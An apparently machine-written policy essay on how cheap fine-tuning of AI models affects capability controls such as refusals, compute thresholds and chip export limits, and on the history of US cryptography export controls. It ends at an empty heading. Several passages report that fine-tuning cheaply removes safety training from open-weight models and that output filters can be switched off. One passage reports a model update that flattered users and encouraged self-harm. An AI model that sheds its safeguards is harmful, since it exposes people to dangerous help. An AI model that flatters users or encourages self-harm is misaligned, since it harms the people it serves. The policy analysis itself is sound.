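# Falling costs of preference fine-tuning and the durability of AI capability controls

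## What capability controls are and where training cost comes in

A capability control is a rule or technical measure meant to prevent some people from gaining some ability. In artificial intelligence, examples range from export licences for computer chips to a chatbot's trained refusal to help with a nerve agent. Many of these controls rely, openly or not, on capable AI models being expensive to build. Altering a finished model often costs very little, and some controls remain more effective than others despite this.

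Export controls are the oldest of these tools. A government lists certain goods, software or technical knowledge that nobody may send abroad without a licence. The United States controlled encryption this way for decades but had largely stopped by 2000. In 2022 it imposed export controls on advanced AI chips and the equipment for making them, as *Self-Destructing Models* (Henderson, Mitchell and colleagues, 2023) recounts. A narrower US rule, from 2020, covers software that trains a neural network to find objects in satellite images, provided the software has four listed features. The rule does not cover general-purpose models, but the paper points to a later demonstration that used free software to adapt one of them, the image model CLIP, to the same task.

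### How a model comes to exist, and who holds it

A language model is a very large set of numbers, called weights, plus a fairly short program that does arithmetic with them. The weights hold what the model has learned, so whoever has the file of weights has the model.

Developers set the weights in two stages. In the first, pretraining, the model learns to predict enormous amounts of text. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), a survey by more than 100 experts, says this stage takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips (graphics processing units, or GPUs). It puts the cost of developing a leading system from scratch at hundreds of millions of dollars. Pretraining produces a base model, which can continue a text but has had little practice at answering questions or declining to answer them.

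Post-training is all the training that follows pretraining. Developers may train the model further on a smaller set of chosen examples (fine-tuning), use comparisons between answers to make it favour the preferred kind (preference fine-tuning), or reward it for solving maths problems and writing working code (reinforcement learning). Kaplan (2026), chief science officer of the AI company Anthropic, writes in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* that the reinforcement-learning stage teaches models to solve science problems and write code, and also to be helpful, honest and harmless. Post-training therefore supplies some of a model's ability and most of its restraint. Cheaper post-training raises two separate worries, that outsiders can more easily remove the restraint and that they can more easily add to the ability.

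Training compute, the usual measure of how much training a model has had, is counted in floating-point operations (FLOP), each a single addition or multiplication. A common rule of thumb is six operations per weight for every token, or word fragment, of training text. By this rule, training a model with 32 billion weights on 5.5 trillion tokens takes about 10^24 FLOP. Kaplan puts most of the Claude models that Anthropic released in 2026 under 10^26 FLOP.

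Control also depends on who has the model's weights. Anyone can download, run and change the weights of an open-weight model, while outsiders can use a closed model only by sending requests to a service. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien and colleagues, 2026) illustrates the difference with two OpenAI releases. When outside testers found that an April 2025 update to the closed model GPT-4o flattered users excessively and encouraged self-harm, OpenAI restored the old version. It couldn't do the same for gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight model with over 3 million downloads a month, because existing copies would keep working even if OpenAI stopped offering it. Releasing an improved version helps only if the people running the old one choose to install it, as the *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026) notes.

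### Four costs that debate runs together

"The cost of AI" can mean the cost of first producing a capability, copying it, altering it, or running it. Olmo 3, an open-weight model family from the Allen Institute for AI, a US non-profit, shows how much these costs differ. Its larger version has 32 billion weights and is well short of the frontier, but the institute publishes accounts that most developers keep private.

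*Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025) reports that training the 32-billion-weight reasoning version took about 56 days on 1,024 Nvidia H100 GPUs, roughly 47 of them for pretraining and its extensions and nine for post-training. At $2 per GPU-hour, that is $2.75 million. Finding a recipe that worked cost more than following it. *The Hidden Cost of Thinking* (Morrison, Smith and Strubell, 2026) counts 8.34 million GPU-hours for the whole family, which also includes a smaller model, with 82 percent of that spent on experiments, failed runs and searches for good settings. At the same rate, that is about $16.7 million, excluding the computing that generated artificial training data.

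Epoch AI, a research group, found that final training runs also made up a minority of research computing at three commercial developers, including the Chinese companies MiniMax and Z.ai. Followers should need fewer experiments than pioneers, since they can see what worked. MiniMax's figures fit that idea but Z.ai's do not, so it is still unclear how much experimentation followers can skip.

Copying a model's weights costs almost nothing. A model with 32 billion weights, stored at 16 bits each, takes up 64 gigabytes, which takes about an hour and a half to download over a 100-megabit home connection.

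Someone who has downloaded the model may want to change how it behaves. The Allen Institute's preference stage for the version that answers without lengthy reasoning used 775 GPU-hours, worth $1,550, compared with 1,050,287 GPU-hours for pretraining. The altered model fits in the 80 gigabytes of memory on one H100, so running it privately costs about $2 an hour.

| What someone does with the 32-billion-weight Olmo 3 | Quantity | Cost at $2 per GPU-hour |
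|---|---|---|
| Produce it, with all experiments for the family | 8.34 million GPU-hours | $16.7 million |
| Repeat the final training, recipe known | 56 days on 1,024 GPUs | $2.75 million |
| Alter it: post-training specific to the reasoning version | 96,561 GPU-hours | $193,000 |
| Alter it: post-training specific to the plain version | 7,128 GPU-hours | $14,300 |
| Alter it: preference stage alone | 775 GPU-hours | $1,550 |
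| Run it privately for an hour | 1 GPU-hour | $2 |
| Copy it | 64 gigabytes | disk space and a connection |

The first row and the hour of use differ by nearly seven orders of magnitude. The middle rows matter just as much, because they show that only some post-training is cheap. Teaching the model to reason at length took more than 13 times as many GPU-hours as post-training the plain version. Most of those hours went to generating practice answers, often more than 10,000 tokens long, for the training program to score. Morrison and colleagues describe this as the same work as serving customers on a large scale. It can be very expensive in bulk, even though running a model for an hour is cheap.

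Within post-training, too, developing a method takes far more compute than reusing it. Across the Olmo 3 family, the final preference runs took 1,947 GPU-hours, while the experiments behind them took another 65,322. Someone who uses the published settings can skip nearly all of those experiments. *EngGPT2* (2026), the report on a smaller-budget language model, also describes low post-training costs. Its full training took about 250,000 GPU-hours and cost about €500,000. Post-training accounted for about 4,000 of those GPU-hours, or €8,000 at the same rate.

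### What each control relies on

Capability controls differ more than they appear to. Sorting them by what must stay scarce, expensive or secret for them to work makes it easier to see which are at risk of failing.

Refusals are the most vulnerable control. Developers train a model to decline harmful requests, but that training is stored in the same weights as everything else the model has learned, so further training can remove it from an open-weight model. *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (2026) cites an experiment that undid the safety training of Llama 2-Chat 70B, an open-weight model from Meta, for under $200 of computing. Anyone who has the weights can also switch off separate filters that screen the model's answers. Casper and colleagues conclude that enough fine-tuning can undo the safeguards of any model, so the realistic aim is to make doing so burdensome. Even that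 protection is limited, because once altering a model costs more than training one from scratch, an attacker with the money will train one from scratch.

Controls that rely on the expense of training work only partly. The typical example is a compute threshold, a law that attaches duties to any model trained with more than a set amount of compute. It still covers the company that trains a large model, but not someone who downloads that model and pays only to modify it. All of EngGPT2's post-training took 3.6 × 10^20 FLOP, which is below any threshold aimed at frontier models. This gap hardly matters if the modification adds nothing dangerous. But the *International AI Safety Report 2026* finds that recent gains in capability have come increasingly from post-training and from extra compute at the time of use, which weakens the assumption that danger rises with the size of the original training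 run.

Chip export controls make it harder to assemble the thousands of GPUs that pretraining needs. Cheap fine-tuning does not change that, but it does mean that the controls protect less. Henderson and colleagues argue that they may restrict pretraining but do not necessarily restrict running a model, or adapting it on a small scale, once the weights are available. By 2023 hobbyists were running a Llama model with billions of weights on a MacBook Pro. Large-scale reinforcement learning and mass deployment still need a lot of chips, so the controls do not obviously fail.

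Keeping weights secret is a different kind of barrier. Cheap post-training doesn't weaken it, because nobody can fine-tune a file they do not have, but it can fail or be bypassed in other ways. Weights can leak. Meta gave its first Llama model only to approved applicants in 2023, but it was soon on the file-sharing network BitTorrent. Outsiders can also train their own model on a closed model's answers, a method called distillation, which passes on some of the closed model's ability. And a rival may publish a model that is nearly as good. Epoch AI's *Data Insights* reported in October 2026 that the best open-weight model in cyber capabilities, Z.ai's GLM-5.3, was six to seven months behind the closed frontier, so by that measure secrecy delays outsiders' access to such capabilities by about half a year.

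Control of access means deciding who may use a hosted model and on what terms. The host can check customers' identities, watch for misuse and close accounts. Licence terms on open weights also restrict use, but they are much weaker because the developer must find the offender and then a court willing to act. Hosted models are vulnerable too, because many companies sell fine-tuning as a service. *The Open-Weight Paradox* (2026) cites an attack that worked on both the open-weight Llama 2 and OpenAI's closed GPT-3.5 Turbo, and argues that restricting open weights therefore leaves the more fundamental vulnerability untouched. The evidence supports the claim that both kinds of model are vulnerable better than it supports this conclusion about restrictions. A host that sells fine-tuning can inspect the training data, test the altered model or withdraw the service, but nobody can do this to weights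 that a stranger has downloaded. *MAIAM* also says that closed models have the problem, but that removing safeguards is far cheaper and cannot be reversed when the weights are public.

### When a control counts as durable

A control is durable if it still changes who can do what after the relevant cost has fallen.

The relevant cost depends on the control. For refusals on an open-weight model, it is the cost of altering the model, which has already fallen. For a compute threshold or a chip control, it is mainly the cost of producing a model. "Changes who can do what" is a deliberately modest standard. An identity check meets it by stopping amateurs who would otherwise have got through, even if it fails against a foreign intelligence service.

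Production costs for any fixed level of ability are also falling. *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities* (Pilz, Heim and Brown, 2023) explains why with a short model. A sum of money *i* buys *f_h(i)* operations, where *f_h* is the price performance of hardware. Those operations yield a performance *p = f_a(f_h(i))*, where *f_a* is the efficiency of the training algorithms. As both functions improve, a given performance needs less money each year (the access effect), and a given sum buys more performance (the performance effect). For example, training an image classifier to 93 percent accuracy on ImageNet, a standard test, cost over $1,000 in 2017 and $5 in 2021.

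Because of the access effect, a control that relies on expense alone to guard a fixed ability will eventually stop working. *Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI* (2024) notes that 29 organisations had by then trained 56 models with more compute than GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 model, and that a rule set at that level would in time cover small firms and perhaps private individuals. But the performance effect means that the biggest spenders keep reaching new abilities first, so a rule that rises with the frontier can stay useful even after each ability it once covered has spread. Publishing a model's weights disrupts both effects, because it immediately and permanently spares everyone else the cost of producing the model.

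Delay is harder to classify. A control that holds an ability back for seven months changes who has that ability for only those seven months. Such a control isn't durable, but it may be well worth having if defenders use the time.

### Why people reach for cryptography

The obvious precedent is the US controls on encryption, which tried to keep software from foreigners even though anyone could copy it and it had thousands of innocent uses. In *The Malicious Use of Artificial Intelligence*, Brundage, Avin and colleagues (2018) listed four similarities between AI and cryptography: both run on general-purpose hardware, consist of algorithms and so have no physical form, have a very wide range of legitimate applications, and can protect as well as harm. From this they predicted that governments might default to the same kind of controls for AI, and they warned that this may be a path to avoid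 or at least to take very cautiously. They cited the trouble that states had in regulating encryption and network security tools through the Wassenaar Arrangement, an agreement among governments to coordinate such export controls. They also doubted that limiting the spread of AI code could succeed fully on its own, because compliance is never perfect and a well-funded adversary can steal the code.

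The comparison between AI models and encryption algorithms works very well for copying a model and tolerably for running one, but less well for building one. An encryption algorithm needs no pretraining, and a competent programmer with a published description can write a working version on an ordinary computer. Someone with a full description of how to build a frontier model would still need the chips and the money.

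## How the US export controls on cryptography worked

Encryption scrambles a message so that only someone with the right key, a secret number, can read it. This makes it harder for the US National Security Agency (NSA) to intercept and understand foreign communications. To protect the NSA's work, the US government controlled what encryption American companies could sell abroad for about fifty years after the Second World War. Within the United States, anyone could legally make, sell and use encryption of any strength.

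### Two lists and who chose between them

The National Research Council's *Cryptography's Role in Securing the Information Society* (1996) traces peacetime export licensing to the Export Control Act of 1949. The act let the executive branch decide which goods and technical data needed a licence, and exempted most of those decisions from public comment and court review.

The US developed two export control regimes. The State Department kept the Munitions List for military goods, and the Commerce Department kept the Commerce Control List for dual-use goods, which have both civilian and military uses. In the early years hardly anyone but governments bought cipher machines, so officials put all cryptography on the Munitions List, regardless of its function or buyer. According to Diffie and Landau (2000), in *The Export of Cryptography in the 20th Century and the 21st*, it stayed there long after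 most observers had stopped finding this reasonable.

The choice of list mattered a great deal, because the two departments worked under very different rules. The National Research Council compared them as they stood in 1996:

| | Munitions List (State) | Commerce Control List (Commerce) |
|---|---|---|
| What brings a product under it | A broad category that is "inherently military" | Measured performance |
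| Grounds for refusing a licence | Very general, such as the national interest | Narrow, such as a high risk of diversion to a barred country |
| Time limit for a decision | None | 120 days |
| Approval before export | Needed | Often not needed |
| Equivalent products on sale abroad | State may ignore them | Commerce must consider them |
| Review by a judge | No | Yes |

The State Department had to judge whether an export was militarily unwise, but was not required to consider whether a refusal would keep the product from the customer. It could therefore block a sale even when the customer would buy the same thing elsewhere.

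The State Department also decided which list applied. A company that thought its product belonged on the Commerce list could ask for a ruling through a procedure called commodity jurisdiction. If the company succeeded, the government reviewed the product once and then largely left it alone. But the State Department ruled product by product, and it usually released only the object code, the finished program in a form that is hard to modify. The source code, which programmers can read and change, generally stayed on the Munitions List.

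The State Department took advice from the NSA on cryptography, and many companies saw the NSA as the real decision-maker. That was mostly right, but the State Department sometimes refused exports for its own reasons. When a US bank wanted encryption for a branch in China, the department held up the export because of China's human rights record, and a Swiss firm got the contract. The NSA tended to get the blame for such decisions even when it had been willing to approve the sale.

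### What a licence involved

Most of the work came before the application, when a company discussed its design with the NSA and learned what it would have to change. Officials told the National Research Council that they approved nearly all applications and took a few weeks at most. Companies replied that those few weeks excluded months of negotiation before filing, and that they didn't file when the NSA had told them to expect a refusal. Both accounts can be true, so the approval rate is a poor measure of how strict the system was. A refused company had no independent body to appeal to and might never learn the reasons, which could be classified.

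A munitions licence named the product, the foreign customer and the permitted uses. The exporter had to write those limits into the sales contract and take reasonable steps to enforce them. A customer who broke them risked prosecution in US courts, seizure of any US assets and a ban on buying further American exports.

This suited sales of fighter aircraft much better than sales of software. Software companies usually sell through resellers, who may not know the final buyer or may not want to name them. Diffie and Landau add that approval could take weeks or months, often longer than businesses allowed for buying even a major system. From 1983 the government also issued distribution licences, which let a company ship to many users through an approved foreign distributor.

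The controls had exceptions. Products made only for banking and money transfers could have encryption of any strength, because officials wanted the world's financial system to be secure. By 1990 the Commerce Department had taken over control of products that only checked identities or detected tampering, since these did not hide the content of messages. American-controlled firms abroad could usually get strong encryption for internal use. But one multinational had trouble getting encryption to a support office in China because a Chinese company owned the site, and intruders there apparently copied its computer files.

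The controls also reached beyond finished encryption products. The State Department and the NSA claimed authority over software that contained no encryption if it had a "socket" where the user could add some. The rules on technical data were so broad that it was unclear whether teaching a cryptography course to foreign graduate students was legal, although the government rarely enforced them that far.

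### CoCom and the allies

A country that restricts exports alone mostly loses the business to other countries. The United States therefore worked through CoCom, the Coordinating Committee for Multilateral Export Controls, founded in 1949. Its 17 members were Japan, Australia and most of NATO. They agreed on lists of goods, including cryptography, to keep from the Soviet bloc and other hostile states, and each member then licensed its own exporters. Galeev and Sastry note in *The Cold War History of Export Controls* that no treaty bound the members and that only the United States controlled re-exports, the onward sale of its goods from one foreign country to another.

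*The International Scope of Cryptography Policy*, an appendix to the National Research Council's report, credits CoCom with leaving the Soviet Union with fewer computers, many of them outdated. CoCom's controls worked best when the technology came from the United States or when members agreed on the danger. They worked less well when countries outside the group learned to make the goods, when members disagreed about the risk, or when the goods had civilian uses. The appendix warns that all three problems already affected cryptography or could later.

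In 1991, CoCom decided to allow exports of mass-market and public-domain encryption software, according to Koops's *Crypto Law Survey* (2005). Most members followed the decision, but the United States kept its own stricter rules. Reason's *Code Words* (1992) slightly overstated the change when it reported that the allies had "revoked their own bans", because other kinds of cryptography stayed on their control lists even after CoCom dissolved in March 1994. Another member, Australia, was also strict and required Defence Ministry approval for cryptographic products, according to *Cryptography and Liberty*, by the civil-liberties coalition GILC.

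Still, the US controls were much broader than other countries', which applied mostly to a few hostile states. On paper, an American company needed the same munitions licence to sell encryption to Britain as to Saudi Arabia. By the 1990s the policy depended much more on America's share of the software market than on its alliances. Some governments were content with this and relied on the US controls to keep strong encryption out of their own countries.

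### Key length and the 40-bit arrangement

As civilian demand for encryption grew, officials tried to distinguish civilian from military encryption by its strength. Diffie and Landau compare this to classing guns by calibre, and explain that it failed because encryption good enough for a billion-dollar bank transfer is also good enough for a top-secret message.

The usual measure of an encryption method's strength is key length, the number of bits (ones and zeros) in the key. The simplest attack is to try every key. A key of *n* bits has 2^*n* possible values, so each added bit doubles the attacker's work but adds almost no computation for the user. A 40-bit key has about 1.1 trillion possible values, and a 56-bit key has about 72,000 trillion. Key length is an accurate measure of strength only if the method has no flaw that lets an attacker avoid trying every key.

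In 1992 Representative Mel Levine introduced a bill to free exports of any commercially available encryption program. The NSA then agreed to a compromise with the industry, which the Bush administration and the Software Publishers Association announced on 17 July. Software that used RC2 or RC4, two encryption methods from RSA Data Security, could move to the Commerce list after a quick review if its keys were no longer than 40 bits. Reason reported that anything else still needed permission, though industry representatives could meet the NSA twice a year to ask for looser rules.

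The detailed conditions blocked obvious ways around the limit. The program had to prevent users from altering the encryption or lengthening the keys, and it could not apply both methods to the same data. The State Department also sent each company test data and a key, and checked that the product encrypted the data correctly. It published these conditions in a departmental newsletter, so it could change them without public comment.

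The National Research Council looked for an analytical basis for the 40-bit key limit, found none, and concluded that it was most likely a political compromise. Many outsiders assumed that the NSA would approve only what it could easily break, so every approved product looked unsafe. The panel observed that, by this reasoning, no limit the government accepted could satisfy buyers.

Diffie and Landau estimate that a personal computer of 1992 could break a 40-bit key in about a month by trying every possibility. That was too weak to protect product plans, and even less adequate for personnel records. A 56-bit key takes 2^16 (65,536) times as much work to break, so the same computer would have needed about 5,460 years. The US government had used 56-bit keys in its Data Encryption Standard (DES) since 1977, so the easily exportable 40-bit products were far weaker than the standard it recommended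 to American businesses.

Their estimate probably overstates the speed of a personal computer. To try every 40-bit key in a month, it would have had to test about 420,000 a second. In January 1996 a student at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology broke a 40-bit key in eight days on an $83,000 graphics computer that tested about 830,000 a second, only twice that rate. An ordinary 1992 machine may have needed many months. But an attacker could divide the keys among many machines, so even a key that would take one computer a year to break gave little protection.

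The NSA disliked the limit too. Its interception equipment had to select messages for recording within a fraction of a second. Diffie and Landau argue that if even a few percent of the world's traffic had used 40-bit encryption, sorting it would have become a serious problem, because an agency that can break one message in a reasonable time still can't break all of them to find the ones that matter.

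### How better hardware erodes a fixed limit

A fixed key length gives less protection every year because computers get faster. IEEE's *Minimal key lengths for symmetric ciphers for commercial security* (1996) reported that seven specialists, including Diffie, advised the software industry to use keys of at least 75 bits for data needing protection at the time, and at least 90 bits for new systems meant to stay secure for 20 years. The extra 15 bits allowed for a loss of one bit of protection every 16 months.

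Take Diffie and Landau's month for a 40-bit key in 1992 as the starting point. After *m* more months, a new personal computer would need this long to try every *n*-bit key:

time in months = 2^(*n* − 40 − *m*/16)

| Year | 40-bit key | 56-bit key |
|---|---|---|
| 1992 | 1 month | 5,460 years |
| 1997 | 2.2 days | 406 years |
| 2002 | 4 hours | 30 years |
| 2012 | 79 seconds | 2 months |

If the starting estimate is too low by some factor, every time in the table rises by that factor, but the rate of decline stays the same. The extra 16 bits delay an attack by about 21 years. The times assume a single ordinary computer, so an attacker with more money could reach the same point years earlier.

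So an unchanged 40-bit rule became stricter every year, in the sense that the products it allowed were worth less and less to buyers. To hold protection at the 1992 level, the government would have had to raise the limit to 43 bits by 1996 and 46 by 2000. That level was already low. *Selecting Cryptographic Key Sizes* assumes that 56-bit DES was secure enough for business until 1982. At one extra bit every 16 months, the same security in 1992 would have required about 63 or 64 bits.

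### Why Americans got weak encryption too

The controls applied only to exports, but they weakened encryption inside the United States as well. Diffie and Landau attribute this to how computer companies designed and sold their products. A typical American computer company made more than half its sales abroad, so it needed products it could export. Nobody bought a computer system mainly for its security, and security had to be designed in from the start because it was hard to add later. A company could make a strong version for Americans and a weak one for everyone else, but this was expensive, the two versions had to work together, and foreign customers would notice that theirs was worse.

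The National Research Council found that most of the extra cost of a second version came from marketing, manufacturing, supporting and maintaining two versions for years afterwards, rather than from writing it. Companies would have paid this cost if enough Americans had demanded strong encryption, but few did, so the easiest course was to sell everyone the version that would pass export review.

Netscape made two editions of its web browser, Navigator. People abroad could download the internet edition, so Netscape limited its encryption to 40-bit keys, which the company could easily export. Netscape sold the other edition in shrink-wrapped boxes in the United States and Canada, with keys of up to 128 bits. Trying every 128-bit key takes 2^88 times as much work as trying every 40-bit key, or about 300 trillion trillion times as much. But most Americans used the weaker internet edition because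 downloading it was much more convenient than buying a box.

In the summer of 1995 Damien Doligez, of the French research institute INRIA, took up a public challenge to decrypt an order form sent to Netscape's online shop with 40-bit encryption. Using about 120 workstations and a few larger computers, he recovered the customer's name and address, both fictitious, in eight days. He said that many people had access to that much computing power.

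Microsoft planned to ship Windows NT 4 worldwide with a 40-bit encryption module as the default. American customers could replace it with a stronger one, but the National Research Council expected that many never would.

Diffie and Landau argue that the government came to use export controls at least as much for their effect at home as for their effect abroad. There is better evidence for the domestic effect than for the motive. The FBI told the National Research Council that the controls may well have slowed the spread of encryption products within the United States, so officials knew about the effect. That doesn't prove that they kept the controls for this reason, though it would have given them one less reason to drop them.

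### What it meant to succeed for forty years

Diffie and Landau conclude that the United States used export controls for fifty years to prevent the widespread deployment of cryptography, and that the policy succeeded for forty of those years. Both disliked the controls and wanted them loosened further, so they had no reason to exaggerate the success.

Much of that success was easy, however, because for the first half of the period there was almost no civilian market to hold back, and American companies lost little by staying out of it. The harder test began in the 1970s, when DES and public-key cryptography, which lets strangers communicate securely without first sharing a secret key, put strong methods into the open literature. The controls still held for about thirteen years, from the adoption of DES in 1977 to about 1990, even though the technology was already public.

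The export controls worked without keeping the mathematics secret. The government tried to gain legal control over cryptographic research, but a study group that the NSA had hoped would support this recommended only that researchers voluntarily send papers to the agency before publication. The NSA asked for few changes, and the National Research Council found no lasting harm to academic work. By March 1996, the security company Trusted Information Systems had counted 1,181 encryption products worldwide.

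The controls delayed ordinary use of encryption on a large scale. Senior intelligence officials told the panel that they expected encryption to spread eventually and wanted to slow it down. They also valued licensing as a way to learn how American products worked and to influence their design. On this view, small leaks did not matter much. Discussing the free email program PGP, the panel explained that two copies of a good encryption program abroad were no plausible threat to national security, but 20 million might be. Inconvenience also helped the controls work, because each extra step put off some users and gave others a chance to make mistakes.

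The policy did advance that aim. American companies made over half of the world's information technology sales, and few foreign rivals offered encryption built into everyday software. Many standalone foreign encryption products were poor. One British program accepted a single-character key, and a New Zealand product also had no minimum key length. American products were not necessarily better, but it still suited the NSA for foreigners to use weak products. The controls did little against major powers, which designed their own encryption, some of it unbreakable in practice.

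It is harder to say how much of the delay the controls caused. Encryption was rare in the United States too, partly because the controls weakened American products but also because most people and businesses gave little thought to security. Diffie and Landau wrote in 2000, after the government had largely given way, that encryption still protected only a minuscule fraction of the world's communications. They blamed political opposition in part, but also said that encryption is hard to build into communication systems and of little use until almost everyone has it.

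## Why the cryptography controls gave way

In 1990 the export controls still kept strong encryption out of most everyday software. By the end of 2000 American companies could sell it, with keys of any length, to most foreign customers. The government relaxed the controls in stages, often too late to satisfy anyone. When it allowed exports with 56-bit keys in 1998, buyers already wanted 128-bit keys.

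### PGP and the printed book

In June 1991 the American programmer Philip Zimmermann released Pretty Good Privacy (PGP), a free program that encrypted email with keys far longer than the export rules allowed. In *PGP Marks 10th Anniversary*, Zimmermann (2001) recalls giving it to two friends to distribute. One posted it to Peacenet, a network used by political activists all over the world. The other posted it to an internet newsgroup and, at Zimmermann's request, marked it "US only". The label did not stop anyone from downloading it, and PGP soon spread abroad.

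Zimmermann's *Author's preface to the book* (1995) explains that he hurried to get PGP into circulation before Congress could ban programs like it. A 1991 Senate bill contained a resolution that makers of communication systems should give the government a way to read messages. The resolution failed, but by then volunteers in several countries were improving the program.

US Customs opened a criminal investigation in 1993, and prosecutors dropped it in early 1996 without giving a reason. Zimmermann (2021), in *PGP Marks 30th Anniversary*, admits he wanted PGP to spread worldwide but couldn't say so at the time because saying it would have helped prove intent. The investigation also gave PGP a lot of publicity.

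While the case was open, MIT Press printed PGP's entire source code as a book, in a typeface that a scanner could easily read. The government claimed control over source code in electronic form but never quite claimed control over printed code. It had already allowed the export of Bruce Schneier's textbook *Applied Cryptography*, which contained working code. When the engineer Phil Karn asked to export the same code on a diskette, the State Department refused. Karn sued, and in March 1996 a judge dismissed his suit as a political question.

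Diffie and Landau suspect that prosecutors gave up because of the PGP book, though they infer this from the timing. The rules did leave a gap for printed code, and people used it. *Text Formatting in Literary Works* (Antonomasia, 1997) describes how PGP's publisher printed the code of version 5.0, and people then legally took copies to Europe and scanned them back into computers.

### Clipper and key recovery

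In April 1993 the Clinton administration offered companies a way to export strong encryption, provided that the government could read the encrypted messages. The plan, called key escrow, used a tamper-resistant chip named Clipper. Two agencies would each hold half of each chip's built-in secret key. When two Clipper telephones began a call, they set up a temporary 80-bit key and sent a copy of it encrypted with the chip's key. Police with a court order could record the call, obtain both halves of the chip's key, decrypt the temporary key and listen. For anyone else, trying every 80-bit key would take about 17 million times as much work as trying every 56-bit key.

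*Key Escrow from a Safe Distance* (Blaze, 2011) traces the plan to a telephone encryption device announced in 1992 by AT&T, Blaze's employer at the time. Officials feared that criminals would use the device, so the NSA hurriedly designed the Clipper chip and the government persuaded AT&T to switch to it, partly by agreeing to buy a large number of the new devices, which cost over $1,000 each. No other company ever made a full product with the chip.

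In 1994 Blaze found that a user could keep Clipper's strong encryption and shut the police out. The receiving chip checked the encrypted copy of the key with a 16-bit checksum, a short number meant to reveal errors. A user could find a false copy that passed by chance after about 65,000 attempts. NIST (1994), the government's standards agency, replied that the design still met its basic objective and that use of the technology was voluntary. That was a weak defence because the plan was meant to preserve wiretaps, and criminals could use other encryption. PGP was free, and software encryption was becoming fast enough to make special chips unnecessary.

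In the summer of 1996 the National Research Council published a study of encryption policy that Congress had requested. Its panel concluded that the benefits of wider encryption outweighed the harms. The panel recommended that the government relax export controls gradually but keep some of them, and that products using DES, the government's own 56-bit standard, be easy to export. Critics of the government had expected little from the panel because it was full of former officials, and 13 of its 16 members had security clearances.

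In November 1996 President Clinton moved civilian encryption from the State Department's Munitions List to the Commerce Department's list. Industry had wanted a change like this for years, but companies doubted that it would make much difference, because the licensing staff moved to Commerce too and the Justice Department joined the process.

That autumn the administration also offered to let companies export 56-bit products fairly freely during 1997 and 1998 if they promised to develop key recovery, a new name for arrangements that let the authorities obtain a spare key. A month after the offer took effect, The Independent's *Security fears give hackers an easy ride in US* reported that most computer companies had rejected the condition.

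### Breaking keys in public

While officials and companies argued over key length, students and volunteers were trying to break keys of the permitted lengths. Most entered public contests to find the key to a published encrypted message. Clayton collected the results in *Brute force attacks on cryptographic keys*. The first row of the table is Doligez's attack on Netscape, which he announced in *SSL challenge -- broken*.

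| Date | Key | Machines | Cost | Time | Keys tried per second |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| August 1995 | 40-bit | About 120 workstations and a few parallel computers | Idle time | 8 days | 850,000 |
| August 1995 | 40-bit | Computers of about 200 people | Donated time | 32 hours | 4.5 million |
| January 1997 | 40-bit | About 250 university workstations | Idle time | 3.5 hours | 28 million |
| Early 1997 | 48-bit | Up to 5,000 computers at once | Donated time | 13 days | 144 million |
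| 1997 | 56-bit DES | Up to 14,000 computers in a day | Donated time | About 90 days | 4.8 billion |
| Early 1998 | 56-bit DES | Tens of thousands of computers | Donated time | 39 days | 19 billion |
| July 1998 | 56-bit DES | One purpose-built machine | Under $250,000 | 56 hours | 89 billion |
| January 1999 | 56-bit DES | The same machine plus volunteers' computers | As above, plus donated time | 22 hours | 199 billion |

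After the first break, Netscape said that reading one session would take at least $10,000 of computing time. The maker of the graphics computer that an MIT student used in January 1996 put the cost at $584. A year later Goldberg (1997), in *Last nail for US crypto export policy?*, announced that he had broken a 40-bit key on the day the contest opened and recovered the message "This is why you should use a longer key." He was slightly lucky to find the key after trying only about a third of the possibilities, but trying all of them would have taken just 11 hours.

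The 1998 machine had the greatest effect on the argument. The Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a civil-liberties group, built it because officials were saying that only multimillion-dollar computer networks could decrypt a DES message, and that even those would take months. EFF connected an ordinary personal computer to a large array of custom chips and finished the machine in less than a year. According to Rambus' *des key search*, it had more than 37,000 units searching at once, and most of the money went on one-off research and design. A second machine would therefore have been much cheaper.

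This machine was also lucky, finding the key after trying a quarter of the possibilities. On average, the search would have taken nearly five days. At the same speed, the machine could have tried every key of a 40-bit version of DES in about 12 seconds.

Cryptographers were not surprised. Diffie and Martin Hellman had published a design for a $20 million DES-breaking machine in 1977, the year the government adopted the standard. In January 1996, Blaze, Diffie and colleagues estimated in *Minimal Key Lengths for Symmetric Ciphers to Provide Adequate Commercial Security* that $300,000 of custom chips would find a DES key in three hours on average. EFF's machine was nearly 40 times slower, but its slightly smaller budget also covered design. Its five-day attack still disproved the official claim. DES was in 747 products, between a third and a half of the market, so the result applied to encryption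 that businesses were using.

EFF published the chip designs and code only on paper because putting them online might have broken the export rules. COSIC's *EFF DES Cracker Source Code* records that researchers at the Belgian university KU Leuven then began scanning the code.

### The end of the key-length limit

Two months after EFF's demonstration, the government let companies export 56-bit products without promising key recovery. Diffie and Landau call this "too little, too late".

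The administration had more success abroad. The Wassenaar Arrangement, which had replaced CoCom after the Cold War, had 33 members, including former Soviet-bloc countries. In December 1998 they agreed to lift controls on mass-market encryption with keys of up to 64 bits, which implied that they would control anything stronger. A 64-bit limit was more reasonable than a 40-bit one. EFF's machine would have needed more than three years on average to find a 64-bit key, and volunteers who began on a 64-bit challenge in 1997 had tried only 60 percent of the possible keys by October 2001. But the agreement left licensing decisions to each member, and some had never restricted encryption exports.

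Members of Congress had been introducing bills to loosen the controls since 1996, but none had enough support to override the veto that Clinton promised. In 1999, the Security and Freedom through Encryption (SAFE) bill passed all five House committees with jurisdiction over it. The Congressional Research Service's *Encryption Export Controls* records that the Senate Commerce Committee approved a separate bill that year. The SAFE bill was headed for a full House vote when Vice President Al Gore announced, on 16 September, that the administration would change the rules itself. By acting first, the administration kept the power to rewrite the rules later, which a statute could have taken away.

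The new rules came out on 14 January 2000. Key length stopped being a major test of what a company could export, and the type of product and customer mattered instead. A product counted as "retail" if it sold widely and in large volumes, or was freely available, and the seller did not customise it for each user. A company had to submit a retail product for one review, and could ship it after 30 days if the government hadn't objected or asked for more time. People who published open-source encryption code online only had to notify the government.

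In June 2000 the European Union ended controls on encryption exports among its members and to several close partners, including the United States. This again put American companies at a disadvantage, so on 17 July the administration dropped the licence requirement for exports to the same group of countries. Companies still had to submit products for review, but no longer had to wait before shipping.

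### How far falling costs explain the retreat

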